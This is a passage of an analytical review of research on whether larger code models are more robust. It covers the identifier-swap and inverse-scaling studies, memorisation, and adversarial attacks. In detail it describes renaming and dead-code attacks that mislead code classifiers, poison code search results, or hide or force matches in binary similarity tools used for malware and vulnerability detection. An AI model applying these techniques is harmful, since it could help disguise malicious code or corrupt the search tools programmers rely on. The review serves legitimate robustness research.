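Further training also changed the results for models of the same size. The Python version of CodeGen did worse than the multilingual version it was trained from, although it had been the more robust of the two in ReCode. More training on Python may help a model handle an unusual layout or function name but make it worse at handling code in which `len` no longer measures length. OpenAI tuned the larger Codex model on English demonstrations to make two GPT-3.5 models. Both lost the Codex model's advantage on the swap and did worse than the original GPT-3 of the same size.

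Chat models did slightly better under a different procedure. Their makers didn't provide the probabilities needed to compute the loss, so Miceli-Barone and colleagues showed each model both programs and asked which was more likely to be correct. Two early Claude models chose correctly 10% to 18% of the time, and GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 did so less than 4% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. In a separate conversation, GPT-4 correctly explained what the swap line does, but needed three attempts and some prompting to write `len(print(x))`.

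### Why this is not an adversarial attack

Adversarial attacks on code models normally use semantics-preserving edits, which should not change a model's answer. If *m* is the model, *p* the program and *e* the edit, a robust classifier satisfies

*m*(*e*(*p*)) = *m*(*p*)

This property is invariance. The identifier swap requires equivariance, which means that the output has to change in step with the input. If *s* adds the swap line to a prompt and *t* exchanges the two names in a function body, a model that understands the swap satisfies

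*m*(*s*(*p*)) = *t*(*m*(*p*))

A model that ignored every edit would be perfectly robust under the first equation and would always fail the second. Results on the swap therefore aren't attack success rates, and a model that fails here wouldn't necessarily be fooled by renaming a local variable. The two weaknesses might still share a cause, since a model that relies on the usual meaning of names could be misled both when an uninformative name replaces a helpful one and when a familiar name takes on a new meaning.

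The problem is also somewhat artificial, since few programmers would swap `len` and `print`. But Miceli-Barone and colleagues point out that some popular libraries redefine built-in names.

### Learned habit as an explanation

The proposed explanation is that larger models learn common usage more strongly. For example, `print(len(x))` is very common in Python code and `len(print(x))` is very rare. Learning such patterns is partly why larger models predict ordinary code better, but one unusual line in the prompt may not be enough to override them.

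In one experiment, Miceli-Barone and colleagues swapped functions that programmers had defined themselves or taken from libraries, whose names have less standard uses than those of Python's built-ins. The four original GPT-3 models still preferred the wrong body and still showed inverse scaling, but their losses were smaller, a pattern that a weaker habit would produce.

*LLMs Lean on Priors, Not Programming Language Semantics*, by Thimmaiah, Zhang and colleagues (2025), gives a more direct test. They wrote 162 short programs in a simplified version of C, gave each model formal rules defining every operator, and asked it to work out the final values of the variables. In one condition, they swapped the operators' meanings, so that `+` subtracted and `-` added. In another, they replaced the operators with letters from the ancient Caucasian Albanian script. Models had to consult the rules in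 both conditions, but only the swapped meanings contradicted what they had learned in training.

| Model | Usual meanings | Unfamiliar symbols | Swapped meanings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, 14 billion, step by step | 70% | 48% | 2% |
| Qwen2.5, 32 billion, step by step | 77% | 56% | 8% |
| DeepSeek-distilled Qwen, 14 billion | 81% | 40% | 2% |
| DeepSeek-distilled Qwen, 32 billion | 93% | 72% | 21% |
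| QwQ, 32 billion | 98% | 82% | 71% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 100% | 94% | 97% |

The 32-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 could apply unfamiliar rules to more than half of the programs when the symbols were new to it, but to only 8% when the symbols already meant something else. Difficulty in reading the rules can't explain this gap between the last two columns, so the gap is good evidence for learned habit.

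These results give less support to the idea that the habit grows with size. The larger model did better in both pairs. But when the rules were written in a more detailed notation, the larger and smaller models in each pair scored within a percentage point of each other under swapped meanings, at 2% to 4%. Scores this low make a trend hard to detect. They also measure only whether answers were right, so the larger models might still have been more confident in their mistakes, as GPT-3 was.

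Changing the notation cut QwQ's score under swapped meanings from 71% to 7%, so a result can depend heavily on how the rules are written. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 98% in the detailed notation. But on machine-generated programs with a median length of about 800 lines, swapping the meanings cut its accuracy from 69% to 26% in the first notation and to 39% in the second.

### Inverse scaling in ordinary language

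The same effect occurs in tasks without code. In *Inverse Scaling*, McKenzie, Lyzhov and colleagues (2023) report the results of a public contest for tasks on which larger models do worse. In four of the 11 winning tasks, chosen from 99 entries, something in the prompt conflicts with what a model learned in training. One of the four, Redefine, typically uses prompts such as one that redefines π as 462 and asks for its first digit. The correct answer is 4, but a model that falls back on the usual meaning answers 3. In every model family tested, the largest model did worse than the smallest.

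McKenzie and colleagues call a model "larger" if it was trained with more computation, whether through more parameters or more data. They attribute the result to larger models relying more on what they learned in training and less on the prompt. But a small model could score better on Redefine without understanding the redefinition, by copying the first digit of the number it had just read.

In *Inverse scaling can become U-shaped* (2022), Wei, Kim and colleagues show that such trends can reverse. They ran the 11 prize tasks on Google's PaLM models, which have up to 540 billion parameters. As model size increased, performance fell and then rose on six tasks, and rose throughout on one. The other four still showed inverse scaling.

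Wei and colleagues suggest that many of these tasks combine the real task with an easier distractor task. A small model can do neither, so it guesses. A medium-sized model can do only the distractor, so it answers wrongly, while a large enough model can ignore the distractor and do the real task. They didn't test this explanation. Even when performance recovered, the largest model often did no better than the smallest, which had trained on 40 billion tokens, far fewer than the largest.

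Redefine, the task closest to the identifier swap, was one of the four that did not recover. With one solved example in the prompt, its scores were roughly flat across model sizes instead of falling. Asking for step-by-step reasoning raised the largest model's score by about another 6 percentage points but did not help the smaller models.

### Newer models on the identifier swap

The lead author of the swap study later repeated the test on newer models. Miceli Barone, Belle and Payani (2025), in *Program Semantic Inequivalence Game with Large Language Models*, used the version in which a model chooses between two programs:

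| Model | Direct answer | Step by step |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 1.65% | 1.90% |
| GPT-4.1 nano | 2.80% | 14.35% |

GPT-4o mini and GPT-4.1 nano both did worse than GPT-3.5 when answering directly, so two years of general progress had not fixed the problem in small commercial models. Extra practice in reasoning about code did not reliably help either. The researchers trained both models to find inputs on which two similar programs behave differently. This raised GPT-4o mini's score for direct answers to 5.35% but left GPT-4.1 nano's almost unchanged, and it lowered GPT-4.1 nano's step-by-step score to 10.05%.

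Models trained to reason at length did far better. DeepSeek-R1 chose the correct program 94.0% of the time on a tenth of the test set. OpenAI's o1 and o3-mini and a 70-billion-parameter Llama trained on DeepSeek-R1's output also did much better than the two small models. The broad claim that language models fail this test is therefore out of date.

It is unclear whether size contributed to the improvement. In CodeCrash, reasoning training made a large difference between DeepSeek-R1 and the equally large DeepSeek-V3, and it probably did here too. Running the swap test on DeepSeek-V3 would help separate the effects of size and reasoning training. To find out whether the original trend reverses with size alone, researchers would need to score larger models of one family by likelihood, as in the 2023 study.

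### Memorisation

A model could also give the wrong body a higher probability because it has memorised that particular function. The wrong body is the original, which comes from a public repository that at least 100 users had marked as a favourite, so it may well have been in the training data. If larger models memorise more of their training text, they would give the original a higher probability even without a stronger general tendency. Repeating the test on functions written after the models were trained would separate the two explanations, because the models can't have memorised them.

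Larger models generally memorise more. *A Comparative Analysis of LLM Memorization at Statistical and Internal Levels* (2026) reports that the share of memorised sequences rises by a similar amount each time model size grows by the same factor. *Memorization Dynamics of Fill-in-the-Middle Pretraining* (2026) holds training conditions fixed and finds less verbatim recall in a Llama 3.2 model with 1 billion parameters than in one with 3 billion.

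But size may mostly affect how quickly models memorise. *TRAP* (2026) compares models trained with the same recipe and finds that size had only a small effect on how much they memorised, though larger models mainly did so sooner. When the largest model was trained with a ten times lower learning rate, which sets how far each training step moves the parameters, it seemed to memorise less than the smallest. A comparison of models trained with different recipes could therefore show memorisation either rising or falling with size.

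How fast a model learns could still matter if training stops early. *Latent Taxonomies* (2026) trained Pythia models further and measured how fast they memorised new facts and how well they extended those facts to related categories. Larger models memorised faster but were slower to generalise correctly. This fits the idea that a large model can learn what usually appears before it learns the rule behind it, although the experiment was not about code.

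In *Learned or Memorized?*, Djiré, Barr and colleagues (2026) tested eight models with 7 to 33 billion parameters on 19 code benchmarks. They changed each input in small steps, progressively renaming more variables or rewording more of the description. Their sensitivity score is the largest fall in performance from one step to the next. They assume that performance falls suddenly if a model has memorised the answer, but gradually if it understands the problem.

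StarCoder (15 billion parameters) scored about 0.8 on the APPS programming problems, while Qwen2.5-Coder (14 billion) and CodeLlama (13 billion) stayed below 0.4 on most code generation tests. Such large differences between models of nearly the same size suggest that training and design matter a great deal. The study didn't compare models of different sizes within a family, so it can't show whether size matters too.

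The sensitivity score also cannot show that memorisation causes fragility, because it uses fragility as the sign of memorisation. Djiré and colleagues acknowledge that a high score may instead mean that a model never learned enough about the problem. A low score is ambiguous too, since a model trained on many copies of a program might tolerate small changes to it. The APPS result is more informative because StarCoder's training data included APPS. But it also included CodeContests, another of the benchmarks, and StarCoder's sensitivity did not stand out in the same way on that benchmark.

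### Relations between tokens

If larger models relied more on memory, they might also represent less of a program's structure. *A Critical Study of What Code-LLMs (Do Not) Learn*, by Anand, Verma and colleagues (2024), reports something like this. They ran code models with 110 million to 3.7 billion parameters on 3,000 Python programs and counted a link between two tokens when one gave the other at least 5% of its attention. They then compared these links with the program's syntactic relations, such as the one between `if` and its condition, and with its data flow, which traces a variable's value to where it came from.

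At best, the models captured only about 40% of the syntactic relations and 55% of the data-flow relations. CodeGen, the largest model in the study, captured hardly any in its deeper layers. Anand and colleagues conclude that models with billions of parameters encode significantly less about code than models with a few hundred million.

That conclusion is stronger than the evidence allows. The models differ in design, training data and training task as well as size. Each layer also runs several attention calculations, called heads, in parallel, and the comparison across layers uses only the head that best matches the real relations. A larger model could spread the same information over more heads and look worse on this measure.

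A second experiment tested whether the lists of numbers that a model computes for two tokens reveal how the tokens are related. It included three sizes of one model line, CodeT5+. The figures below average the published accuracies over the possible answers:

| CodeT5+ | Distance in the syntax tree | Data flow |
|---|---|---|
| 220 million | 65% | 82% |
| 770 million | 65% | 81% |
| 2 billion | 56% | 81% |

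Only the largest model did worse on syntax, and results on data flow hardly changed. Data flow is probably more important than syntax for handling renaming, because it lets a model follow a variable whatever its name is. If larger models were generally worse at capturing structure, their data flow results should have dropped too.

Anand and colleagues suggest that the larger models make up for weak structure by memorising code, but they didn't measure memorisation themselves. They cite three studies as evidence that memorisation grows with model size. One of these, the identifier-swap experiment, measured a preference for familiar code and could not show whether the models had memorised it.

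## Attacks on source-code embeddings

Anyone who can choose the names in a program can manipulate a model that relies on their usual meaning. Researchers have built attacks that search for the most damaging names, mostly against encoders of about 125 million parameters, and some have then tested the edited programs on much larger models. The larger models were more robust in some of these tests and less robust in others. Many of the tests reuse edits made for a small model, so they can show that a large model is fragile but not that it is robust.

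### How a renaming attack searches

The usual attack works on one program at a time. It estimates which names matter most to the model's answer, tries plausible replacements for each, and keeps the most damaging one. The standard example is ALERT, which Yang, Shi and colleagues (2022) introduced in *Natural Attack for Pre-trained Models of Code*. Awal and colleagues later used it on compressed models. ALERT is a black-box attack, but it needs access to the model's confidence in its answers.

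To rank the names, ALERT hides each occurrence of a variable in turn and records how far the model's confidence in the correct answer falls. The importance of a variable *v* is the sum of these falls:

importance(*v*) = Σᵢ [ *P*(*y* | *c*) − *P*(*y* | *c*₋ᵢ) ]

Here *c* is the program, *y* is the correct answer and *c*₋ᵢ is the program with occurrence *i* of the variable hidden. Suppose a classifier gives the correct answer a probability of 0.90 for the price function. Hiding the four occurrences of `result` one at a time lowers the probability to 0.80, 0.85, 0.88 and 0.87. The importance of `result` is the sum of these drops, 0.10 + 0.05 + 0.02 + 0.03 = 0.20.

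ALERT attacks code models by renaming variables, using replacement names from CodeBERT. CodeBERT was trained partly to fill in hidden tokens, so it can suggest names that fit the surrounding code. For each occurrence of a variable, ALERT collects 60 suggestions and keeps the 30 whose embeddings are closest to that of the original name. It starts with the most important variable and stops if a replacement changes the target model's answer. If none does, it keeps the name that lowered the model's confidence most and moves on to the next variable.

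This greedy search can miss names that do little harm separately but a lot together. When it fails, ALERT switches to a genetic algorithm, which mixes and randomly alters sets of replacements over many rounds and keeps the most damaging ones.

An earlier attack, the Metropolis-Hastings Modifier of 2020, picks variables at random and renames them with random names from a large fixed list. It accepts or rejects each change using a statistical sampling rule based on the model's confidence. The names can be absurd in context. In one function, it renamed `buffer` to `qmp_async_cmd_handler`, while ALERT chose `queue`. Four programmers rated ALERT's names close to 4 out of 5 for naturalness and the older attack's names about 2.

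Yang and colleagues also gave the older attack ALERT's list of natural names, so the two attacks differed only in how they searched. Averaged over three tasks, the older search succeeded against CodeBERT 25% of the time, and ALERT's search succeeded 39% of the time. The same model can therefore look much more or less robust depending on how well the attacker searches.

*CodeAttack* (Jha and Reddy, 2023) extended the approach to models that translate, repair or summarise code. It also ranks tokens by influence and uses CodeBERT to generate substitutes, but it can add or drop an operator, a change the paper compares to a typo. A missing operator can change what a program does, so the reported success rates, such as 97.7% against CodeBERT on translation, don't measure only resistance to semantics-preserving edits.

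### Early results on small encoders

These attacks date from 2020 to 2023, and their targets are small by current standards. ALERT's results still help in judging claims about size, because its two targets, CodeBERT and GraphCodeBERT, have the same architecture and about 125 million parameters each. GraphCodeBERT differs mainly in its training, which included data flow.

| Task | ALERT's success against CodeBERT | ALERT's success against GraphCodeBERT |
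|---|---|---|
| Finding vulnerable functions | 53.6% | 77.0% |
| Detecting duplicated code | 27.8% | 8.0% |
| Identifying the author | 35.8% | 61.5% |

The two models' accuracy on unedited programs was within a percentage point on every task, but their attack success rates differed by 20 to 26 points, and neither model was always the more vulnerable. A gap of this size between a small model and a large one would therefore be weak evidence that size caused it.

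Measured robustness also depends on how long the attack is allowed to run. *An Extensive Study on Adversarial Attack against Pre-trained Models of Code* (Du, Wen and colleagues, 2023) compared five attacks on three models and found that the most successful attack usually queried the model most often. Yang and colleagues, who attacked small encoders, capped the Metropolis-Hastings Modifier at 100 rounds because, in a trial, more than 95% of its successes came before that point. If a larger model takes more rounds to fool, as the larger Pythia classifiers did in experiments by Howe and colleagues, the same cap would make it look more robust than it is.

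### Moving an embedding towards a query

An attacker can edit a piece of code to move its embedding away from those of its true matches, so that a copy goes unnoticed, or towards that of a chosen query, so that a search tool returns irrelevant code. Neither attack needs to produce a wrong label. Attackers can use both strategies on compiled code, with different edits.

Wang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Vulnerable Code Search*, attacked code search in the second way. In one example, they try to make `write_fits`, a function that writes a table to a file, match the query "fastest way to load data". The attack renames the function `load_fast` and its first parameter `data`. The function still writes a file, but its similarity to the query rises from 0.26 to 0.68 when measured with CodeT5+, the model used to design the attack, and from 0.02 to 0.47 with Nomic-embed-code, a model about 60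 times larger.

The attack is white-box on the surrogate. For each token *t* in a name, it estimates how much a replacement *t*′ would raise the similarity:

influence(*t* → *t*′) = (**e**ₜ′ − **e**ₜ) · Σᵢ **g**ᵢ

**e**ₜ and **e**ₜ′ are the embeddings of the old and new tokens. **g**ᵢ is the gradient of the similarity at position *i*, and the sum runs over every position where the token occurs in that name. A positive result means the swap should bring the code closer to the query. Wang and colleagues add a bonus for tokens that resemble words in the query, require the new names to keep the old style of capitals and underscores, and repeat the process five times. All occurrences of a name change together, and distinct names must stay distinct.

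Attacks built on CodeT5+ and on OASIS were tested on both of those models and on two others, Nomic-embed-code and the commercial Voyage-code-3. Across 20,000 pairs of queries and functions, the attacks raised the similarity in more than 93% of cases for every combination of models.

Rises in similarity are hard to compare directly across models, because models use different parts of the similarity scale. On CosQA, a set of Python questions, OASIS gives correct matches an average similarity only 0.21 higher than irrelevant code, while the gap for Nomic-embed-code is 0.40. A rise of 0.2 would therefore cover almost all of the gap for OASIS but only half of it for Nomic-embed-code. The table below divides each model's average rise by its own gap, so 100% means the attack raised the similarity of irrelevant code by the full size of the gap. The C++ figures come from a second test set, CLARC.

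| Target | Parameters | Attack built on CodeT5+, Python | Attack built on CodeT5+, C++ | Attack built on OASIS, Python | Attack built on OASIS, C++ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CodeT5+ | 110 million | 116% (direct) | 98% (direct) | 69% | 47% |
| OASIS | 1.54 billion | 85% | 42% | 64% (direct) | 30% (direct) |
| Nomic-embed-code | 7.07 billion | 99% | 51% | 71% | 33% |
| Voyage-code-3 | Undisclosed | 81% | 41% | 57% | 26% |

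CodeT5+ appears by far the most fragile in the first two columns only because it was the surrogate for those attacks. The attacks built on OASIS are a fairer way to compare CodeT5+, the smallest model, with Nomic-embed-code, since neither was the surrogate. These attacks affected both models equally on Python but affected Nomic-embed-code less on C++. Nomic-embed-code's real advantage may be somewhat larger, because it splits text into tokens almost exactly as OASIS does, which probably helps the attacks transfer to it.

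The comparison between OASIS and Nomic-embed-code gives the opposite result. The attack built on CodeT5+ moved Nomic-embed-code, the larger model, further in both languages. But OASIS had extra training on wrong answers that share keywords with the query, which is almost exactly what this attack produces, and the difference may well come from that training.

### Effects on search results

Wang and colleagues then measured search quality by mean reciprocal rank, which scores each query 100 if the correct function comes first, 50 if second, 33 if third and so on, and averages the scores. For each query, they replaced 10% of the irrelevant functions with attacked versions built on CodeT5+.

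| Model | Python, before | Python, after | C++, before | C++, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CodeT5+ | 74.1 | 1.8 | 58.8 | 2.2 |
| OASIS | 80.6 | 6.0 | 86.5 | 66.0 |
| Nomic-embed-code | 83.0 | 6.0 | 86.2 | 56.0 |
| Voyage-code-3 | 87.1 | 9.5 | 86.9 | 61.3 |

The Python test is too severe to separate the models, because each query has dozens of attacked functions among its candidates and all the scores are near zero. In the more informative C++ test, OASIS and Nomic-embed-code started at almost the same score, but the larger model lost 30 points and the smaller lost 21. Wang and colleagues conclude that scaling up does not naturally make a model more robust. Their results support that conclusion, but not the stronger claim that larger models are more fragile.

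Just five attacked functions aimed at the same query, in a collection of 500, still cut the Python scores by 44 to 54 points. A more realistic test used 20 queries and one collection of 500 functions, with one attacked function aimed at each query. The score fell by 38 points for CodeT5+, 12 for OASIS and 14 for Nomic-embed-code. The correct function usually stayed in the top five, so a programmer who looked past the first result would still have found it.

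The same edits also misled two general-purpose models, GPT-5.4-mini and Gemini-3.1-Pro, which read the candidate functions and choose the one that fits a description. Replacing just two irrelevant candidates lowered average accuracy over five languages from 94.6% to 77.0% for GPT-5.4-mini and from 95.0% to 78.0% for Gemini-3.1-Pro. The drops were almost equal, although OpenAI sells GPT-5.4-mini as a small model and Google sells Gemini-3.1-Pro as a high-end one. Neither company publishes its model's size.

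Names that looked out of place were much less effective against these two models. When Wang and colleagues dropped the requirement to keep the original style, average accuracy under attack recovered to about 90% for both. The embedding models showed no such recovery.

### Why transfer gives only a lower bound

Let *Q*(*x*) be all the permitted edits of a program *x*, and let *T*(*x*) be the few that an attacker made on a surrogate. Since every edit in *T*(*x*) is also in *Q*(*x*),

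share of programs on which some edit in *T*(*x*) works ≤ share on which some edit in *Q*(*x*) works

A high success rate in a transfer attack shows that the target model is fragile, but a low rate doesn't show that it is robust, because the attacker may have used the wrong edits.

An experiment with defences shows how large the difference can be. Wang and colleagues fine-tuned one version of CodeT5+ only on attacked functions marked as wrong answers, and another on a mixture of these and ordinary search data. They tested each version with attacks made earlier on other models and with new attacks built directly against that version.

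| Version of CodeT5+ | Search score | Rise under attack built on the original CodeT5+ | Rise under attack built on OASIS | Rise under direct attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 72.4 | 39.9 | 22.3 | 39.9 |
| Trained on attacked functions only | 34.1 | −22.7 | −15.7 | 7.1 |
| Trained on the mixture | 72.3 | 4.0 | 4.4 | 34.7 |

Rises in similarity are given in hundredths of a unit. The first defence worked but ruined the search tool. The second had no apparent drawback, but a direct attack still raised the similarity almost as much as on the original model. Testing this version only with ready-made attacks would have underestimated its weakness by a factor of about nine. All three versions have 110 million parameters, so model size does not explain the differences between them.

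A large model could likewise seem more robust than it is. ALERT and CodeAttack draw their replacement names from small encoders, and Wang and colleagues also take their gradients from small models. The resulting edits exploit the small model's weaknesses. A large model may not share those weaknesses but may have others that nobody searched for. Anwar and colleagues found this pattern in their deeper transformers.

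Transfer attacks can be stronger than direct ones. Edits made on CodeT5+ raised similarity in OASIS by 0.18 on Python, while the attack built directly on OASIS raised it by 0.14. A direct search can also miss the best edits, so it too gives only a lower bound, though usually a tighter one.

Part of the reason may be that much of this attack doesn't depend on the surrogate. Without the gradient, the attack picks names that resemble words in the query, and this still raised similarity in Nomic-embed-code by 0.35, compared with 0.39 for the full attack. Most of the transferred effect therefore came from keyword matching, a weakness that many search models probably share. An attack using Nomic-embed-code's own gradient might have raised similarity more.

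Attacks on large commercial models have mostly been transferred from other models because direct attacks are expensive. In *Transfer Attacks and Defenses for Large Language Models on Coding Tasks*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2023) cite this expense as their reason for building attacks on a small recurrent network and trying them on GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and two early Claude models. The task was to choose a function's name from a list of 500. The attacks succeeded at least 21% of the time on GPT-4. A prompt that told GPT-4 how to undo the attacks' edits to the code cut this to 4%, but the attacker had not adapted to the new prompt, so the 4% figure is probably too optimistic.

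### Useless code carried over to larger models

Li and Tang (2025), in *A Small Leak Sinks All*, inserted code instead of renaming. Their attack chooses among six additions, including a block under `if False:`, a loop that never runs, an unused variable and a comment. It first finds the three places in a program where hiding the code would move the surrogate's embedding most, then learns by trial and error which addition works best at each place.

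The surrogates were CodeBERT, CodeT5 and UniXcoder. The places in the code that mattered differed widely between these models, with correlations mostly below 0.1, but all three were vulnerable to inserted blocks and loops that never run. So the kind of edit seems to transfer between models better than its position does.

Li and Tang then showed larger models each original program with its edited version and asked whether the two did the same job. They told the models to ignore comments and code that never runs. The table gives the share of pairs that each model wrongly called different, with the range over the three surrogates.

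| Model | Parameters | Programs from a coding contest | C functions from two software projects |
|---|---|---|---|
| StarCoder2 | 3 billion | 7–16% | 16–26% |
| Code Llama | 7 billion | 17–42% | 56–65% |
| StarCoder | Not stated | 7–10% | 3–9% |

Li and Tang suggest that models may become more vulnerable as they scale. Code Llama was less robust than the smaller StarCoder2, which fits this suggestion, but StarCoder was the most robust of all. If they used the standard version of StarCoder, which has about 15 billion parameters, it was also the largest model.

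A more serious flaw is that every pair in the test was equivalent, so a model that always answered "yes" would have had a perfect score. Li and Tang also did not check how often each model answered "no" to two identical programs. The edits may have caused Code Llama's errors, or it may answer "no" more often regardless of the edits. Adding identical pairs and pairs that are not equivalent would separate these explanations, and without them the experiment provides little evidence about the effect of model size.

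### Authorship attribution with larger and smaller models

Dipongkor, Yao and Moran (2025) make the most direct comparison of model sizes in *Reassessing Code Authorship Attribution in the Era of Language Models*. They trained seven models to identify which of 198 programmers wrote a LeetCode solution. They then had GPT-4 rewrite the solutions following 28 instructions, such as removing comments, changing the naming style or turning `for` loops into `while` loops.

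Dipongkor and colleagues checked these edits more carefully than most researchers do. They submitted all 114,016 rewritten programs to LeetCode, which accepted only 42% as correct. A further check for missing or unrequested changes left 35,498 programs. They tested every model on edits from this same set, none of which had been tuned to a small encoder, so the problem with transferred attacks doesn't arise.

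| Model | Parameters | Accuracy on unedited programs | Attack success | Attack success on programs that all models got right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ContraBERT_C | 125 million | 66% | 15.7% | 11.0% |
| ContraBERT_G | 125 million | 66% | 16.6% | 11.2% |
| CodeBERT | 125 million | 60% | 17.8% | 13.4% |
| GraphCodeBERT | 125 million | 66% | 17.9% | 11.8% |
| UniXcoder | 223 million | 68% | 25.4% | 16.1% |
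| DeepSeek-Coder | 1.3 billion | 74% | 28.7% | 19.2% |
| Code Llama | 7 billion | 69% | 56.6% | Not reported |

Attack success rises with model size, and Dipongkor and colleagues conclude that smaller models are more robust. The last column is much stronger evidence for this, because it compares the models on the same programs. The gap between CodeBERT and DeepSeek-Coder is 5.8 points in that column, down from 10.9, so nearly half of the original gap came from programs that only some models had classified correctly.

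Still, the trend rests on very few models. Code Llama was too large for the researchers to train in full on their hardware, so they trained only a small set of added parameters, which they suggest may explain its poor result. UniXcoder's listed size is also doubtful, since its standard version is about as large as CodeBERT. Without these two, the evidence for a size effect comes from a single model, DeepSeek-Coder, which also differs from the encoders in design, training data and the length of code it processes at once.

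Authorship attribution also makes the result harder to interpret, because an edit that preserves what a program computes can destroy the evidence of who wrote it. Someone who always writes `for` loops and comments every step becomes hard to recognise once GPT-4 has removed both, and a careful human expert might also change their mind about who wrote the code. DeepSeek-Coder was the best at recognising style, so its performance may have had further to fall when the style changed. Style shouldn't affect the answer in a task such as finding vulnerabilities, so the same result there would be much better evidence of fragility.

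Extra training made CodeBERT and GraphCodeBERT slightly harder to fool without changing their size. The resulting models, both called ContraBERT, were trained to give similar embeddings to variants of the same code. A pre-transformer network that works on syntax trees failed 42% of the time, more often than every transformer except Code Llama.

### Certificates against renaming

Some methods certify that no edit within a certain limit can change a model's answer, rather than searching for damaging edits. Han, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Enhancing and Reporting Robustness Boundary of Neural Code Models*, describe what they believe is the first such method for code models.

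One defense makes many copies of a program and, in each one, picks 90% of the names at random and inserts, replaces or deletes characters in them. The model classifies every copy, and the majority answer becomes the result. If the majority is large enough, changing a few names in the original program cannot change the result. The certified radius is the number of names that an attacker could change without affecting the result. Renaming a variable counts as one change however often the name occurs.

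The certified radius averaged 1.63 names. In defect detection, voting also cut the average success rate of attacks from 42.4% to 9.7%, while accuracy fell by only 0.29%. But the guarantee is narrow. In one example, renaming two parameters, `nbits` and `inverse`, fools CodeBERT, and a radius of 1 would not rule that out. The guarantee also covers only renaming, not added useless code, and it applies to the vote, not to the model's answer on a single program.

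These averages combine several models, so they aren't enough to determine whether larger models have larger radii. Comparing radii across several sizes of one model family would avoid the main weakness of transferred attacks, because a certificate doesn't depend on how well anyone searched for attacks. A small radius would still be ambiguous, since the model might withstand many more changes than the method can prove.

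## Attacks on models of binary code

Models of compiled code are easy to mislead. In a comparison of eight models, one simple attack hid functions from each model more than 90% of the time. The models differed more in how easily an attacker could force a false match, and much of that difference came from their inputs and training. The comparison provides almost no evidence about how size affects robustness, because the models have very different designs and their parameter counts are not reported.

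### Finding a known function

In binary code similarity detection, an analyst usually searches a large collection for functions related to a query function. Most models rank the collection by how close each function's embedding is to the query's and return the top few results.

Makers of routers and cameras often build libraries such as OpenSSL, which is widely used for encryption, into their devices' software (firmware) without publishing the source code. When someone discovers a flaw in one of these libraries, an analyst can find affected devices by compiling the flawed function and searching firmware for matches. *A Large Scale Study of AI-based Binary Function Similarity Detection Techniques* evaluates nine tools on this task, using 54 real vulnerabilities. Malware analysts run similar searches because a new program that shares functions with a known malware family probably belongs to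 it.

When a model searches for similar binary functions, an untargeted attack makes it miss a true match, while a targeted attack makes it report a false one, for example between malicious code and a harmless library function.

### Edits that must still run

One wrong bit in a machine instruction can crash a program. An added instruction might overwrite a register, one of the processor's small storage slots, that later code needs. Attackers therefore use liveness analysis to find which registers and status flags the program will read again, and add instructions only where they won't overwrite those values.

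A second difficulty is that adding code to a finished binary shifts everything after it, so existing jumps may land in the wrong place. An attacker who has the source code can avoid this by editing the compiler's assembly output, a readable form of the machine instructions, before other tools calculate the final addresses. *Attacking the First-Principle* (Sauger, Marion and colleagues, 2026) uses this method.

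In *On the Lack of Robustness of Binary Function Similarity Systems*, Capozzi, Tang and colleagues (2024) edited an internal representation of each function instead of producing finished programs. They chose edits designed to preserve the function's behaviour. Their search mostly added instructions, either to existing code or in a branch that never runs. These additions made up 83% of the edits in its fully successful untargeted attacks. Reordering existing instructions was the least common edit.

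### Hiding a match and forcing one

Capozzi and colleagues compiled functions from eight open-source projects with two compilers, each at two optimisation levels. Their attacker could query a model without limit and see its similarity scores. In each of 30 rounds, the attack tried edits at the places that most affected the score and usually kept the best one.

Each search covered a collection of 128 functions. The goal of an untargeted attack was to push all four versions of the edited function out of the top ten results, and the goal of a targeted attack was to bring all four versions of another function into the top ten. Each attack's score was the share of the four versions it moved, so moving three counted as 75%.

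By this measure, untargeted attacks succeeded 95.81% of the time on average and targeted attacks 57.06%. Some of these successes would have occurred without an attack. Before any edits, the top ten omitted about 14% of the true matches and included about 7% of the target versions. In collections of 512 functions, untargeted attacks averaged 98.28% and targeted attacks 33.76%, because more functions could fill the same ten places.

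Sauger and colleagues gave their attacker much less access. It could not query the model and knew nothing about its design. It rewrote a function to resemble a target function in the layout of its branches and its mix of instructions. Eight classifiers were tested on the same set of roughly 10,000 edited functions. An attack succeeded if the classifier no longer matched the edited function with its original but did match it with the target. On average, 40% of attacks succeeded.

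The table combines the two experiments. Neither gives parameter counts in its description of the models, so there is no column for size.

| Model | Design | Match hidden (Capozzi and colleagues) | Match forced (Capozzi and colleagues) | Match forced without queries (Sauger and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini | Graph network | 93.0% | 48.3% | Not tested |
| GMN | Graph network that compares pairs | 97.3% | 64.7% | 36% |
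| GGSNN | Graph network | Not tested | Not tested | 32% |
| HermesSim | Graph network | Not tested | Not tested | 25% |
| Zeek | Two-layer network | 95.2% | 26.1% | 74% |
| BinFinder | Fully connected network | 93.8% | 89.0% | Not tested |
| Asm2Vec | Word-embedding method | Not tested | Not tested | 55% |
| SAFE | Recurrent network with attention | 98.3% | 64.8% | Not tested |
| PalmTree | Transformer followed by a recurrent network | 96.7% | 63.6% | Not tested |
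| jTrans | Transformer | 96.0% | 45.3% | 36% |
| CLAP | Transformer with jTrans's architecture | Not tested | Not tested | 32% |
| Trex | Transformer | 96.2% | 54.9% | 34% |

The models rank differently under the two targeted attacks. Zeek was the hardest model to steer in the first experiment and the easiest in the second. It represents a function by short chains of instructions that depend on one another. The attack without queries copies whole blocks of instructions from the target, which may reproduce many of the chains Zeek uses to represent it. Both teams also used re-implementations of Zeek and trained or tested on different programs, so the difference between the attacks may not explain the whole reversal.

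Even within one experiment, the ranking of models depends on how success is defined. Capozzi and colleagues brought at least one of the target's four versions into the top ten in 80.2% of attacks on jTrans and in about as many on SAFE, so the two models are about equally weak against an attacker who needs only one false match. They brought in all four versions in only 14.6% of attacks on jTrans, compared with 47.4% on SAFE.

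As with source code, transferred attacks can make a model look more robust than it is. Untargeted attacks built on the other seven models made BinFinder miss a match only 23% of the time, while direct attacks on BinFinder succeeded 94% of the time.

### Choosing where to edit

Capozzi and colleagues decided where to edit by removing each instruction in turn and measuring how much the similarity score changed. *Explainer-guided Targeted Adversarial Attacks against Binary Code Similarity Detection Models* (Chen, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) replaced this step with an explainer, which estimates how much each part of an input contributed to a model's output. This attack also requires the attacker to know which features the model uses and what type of network it is.

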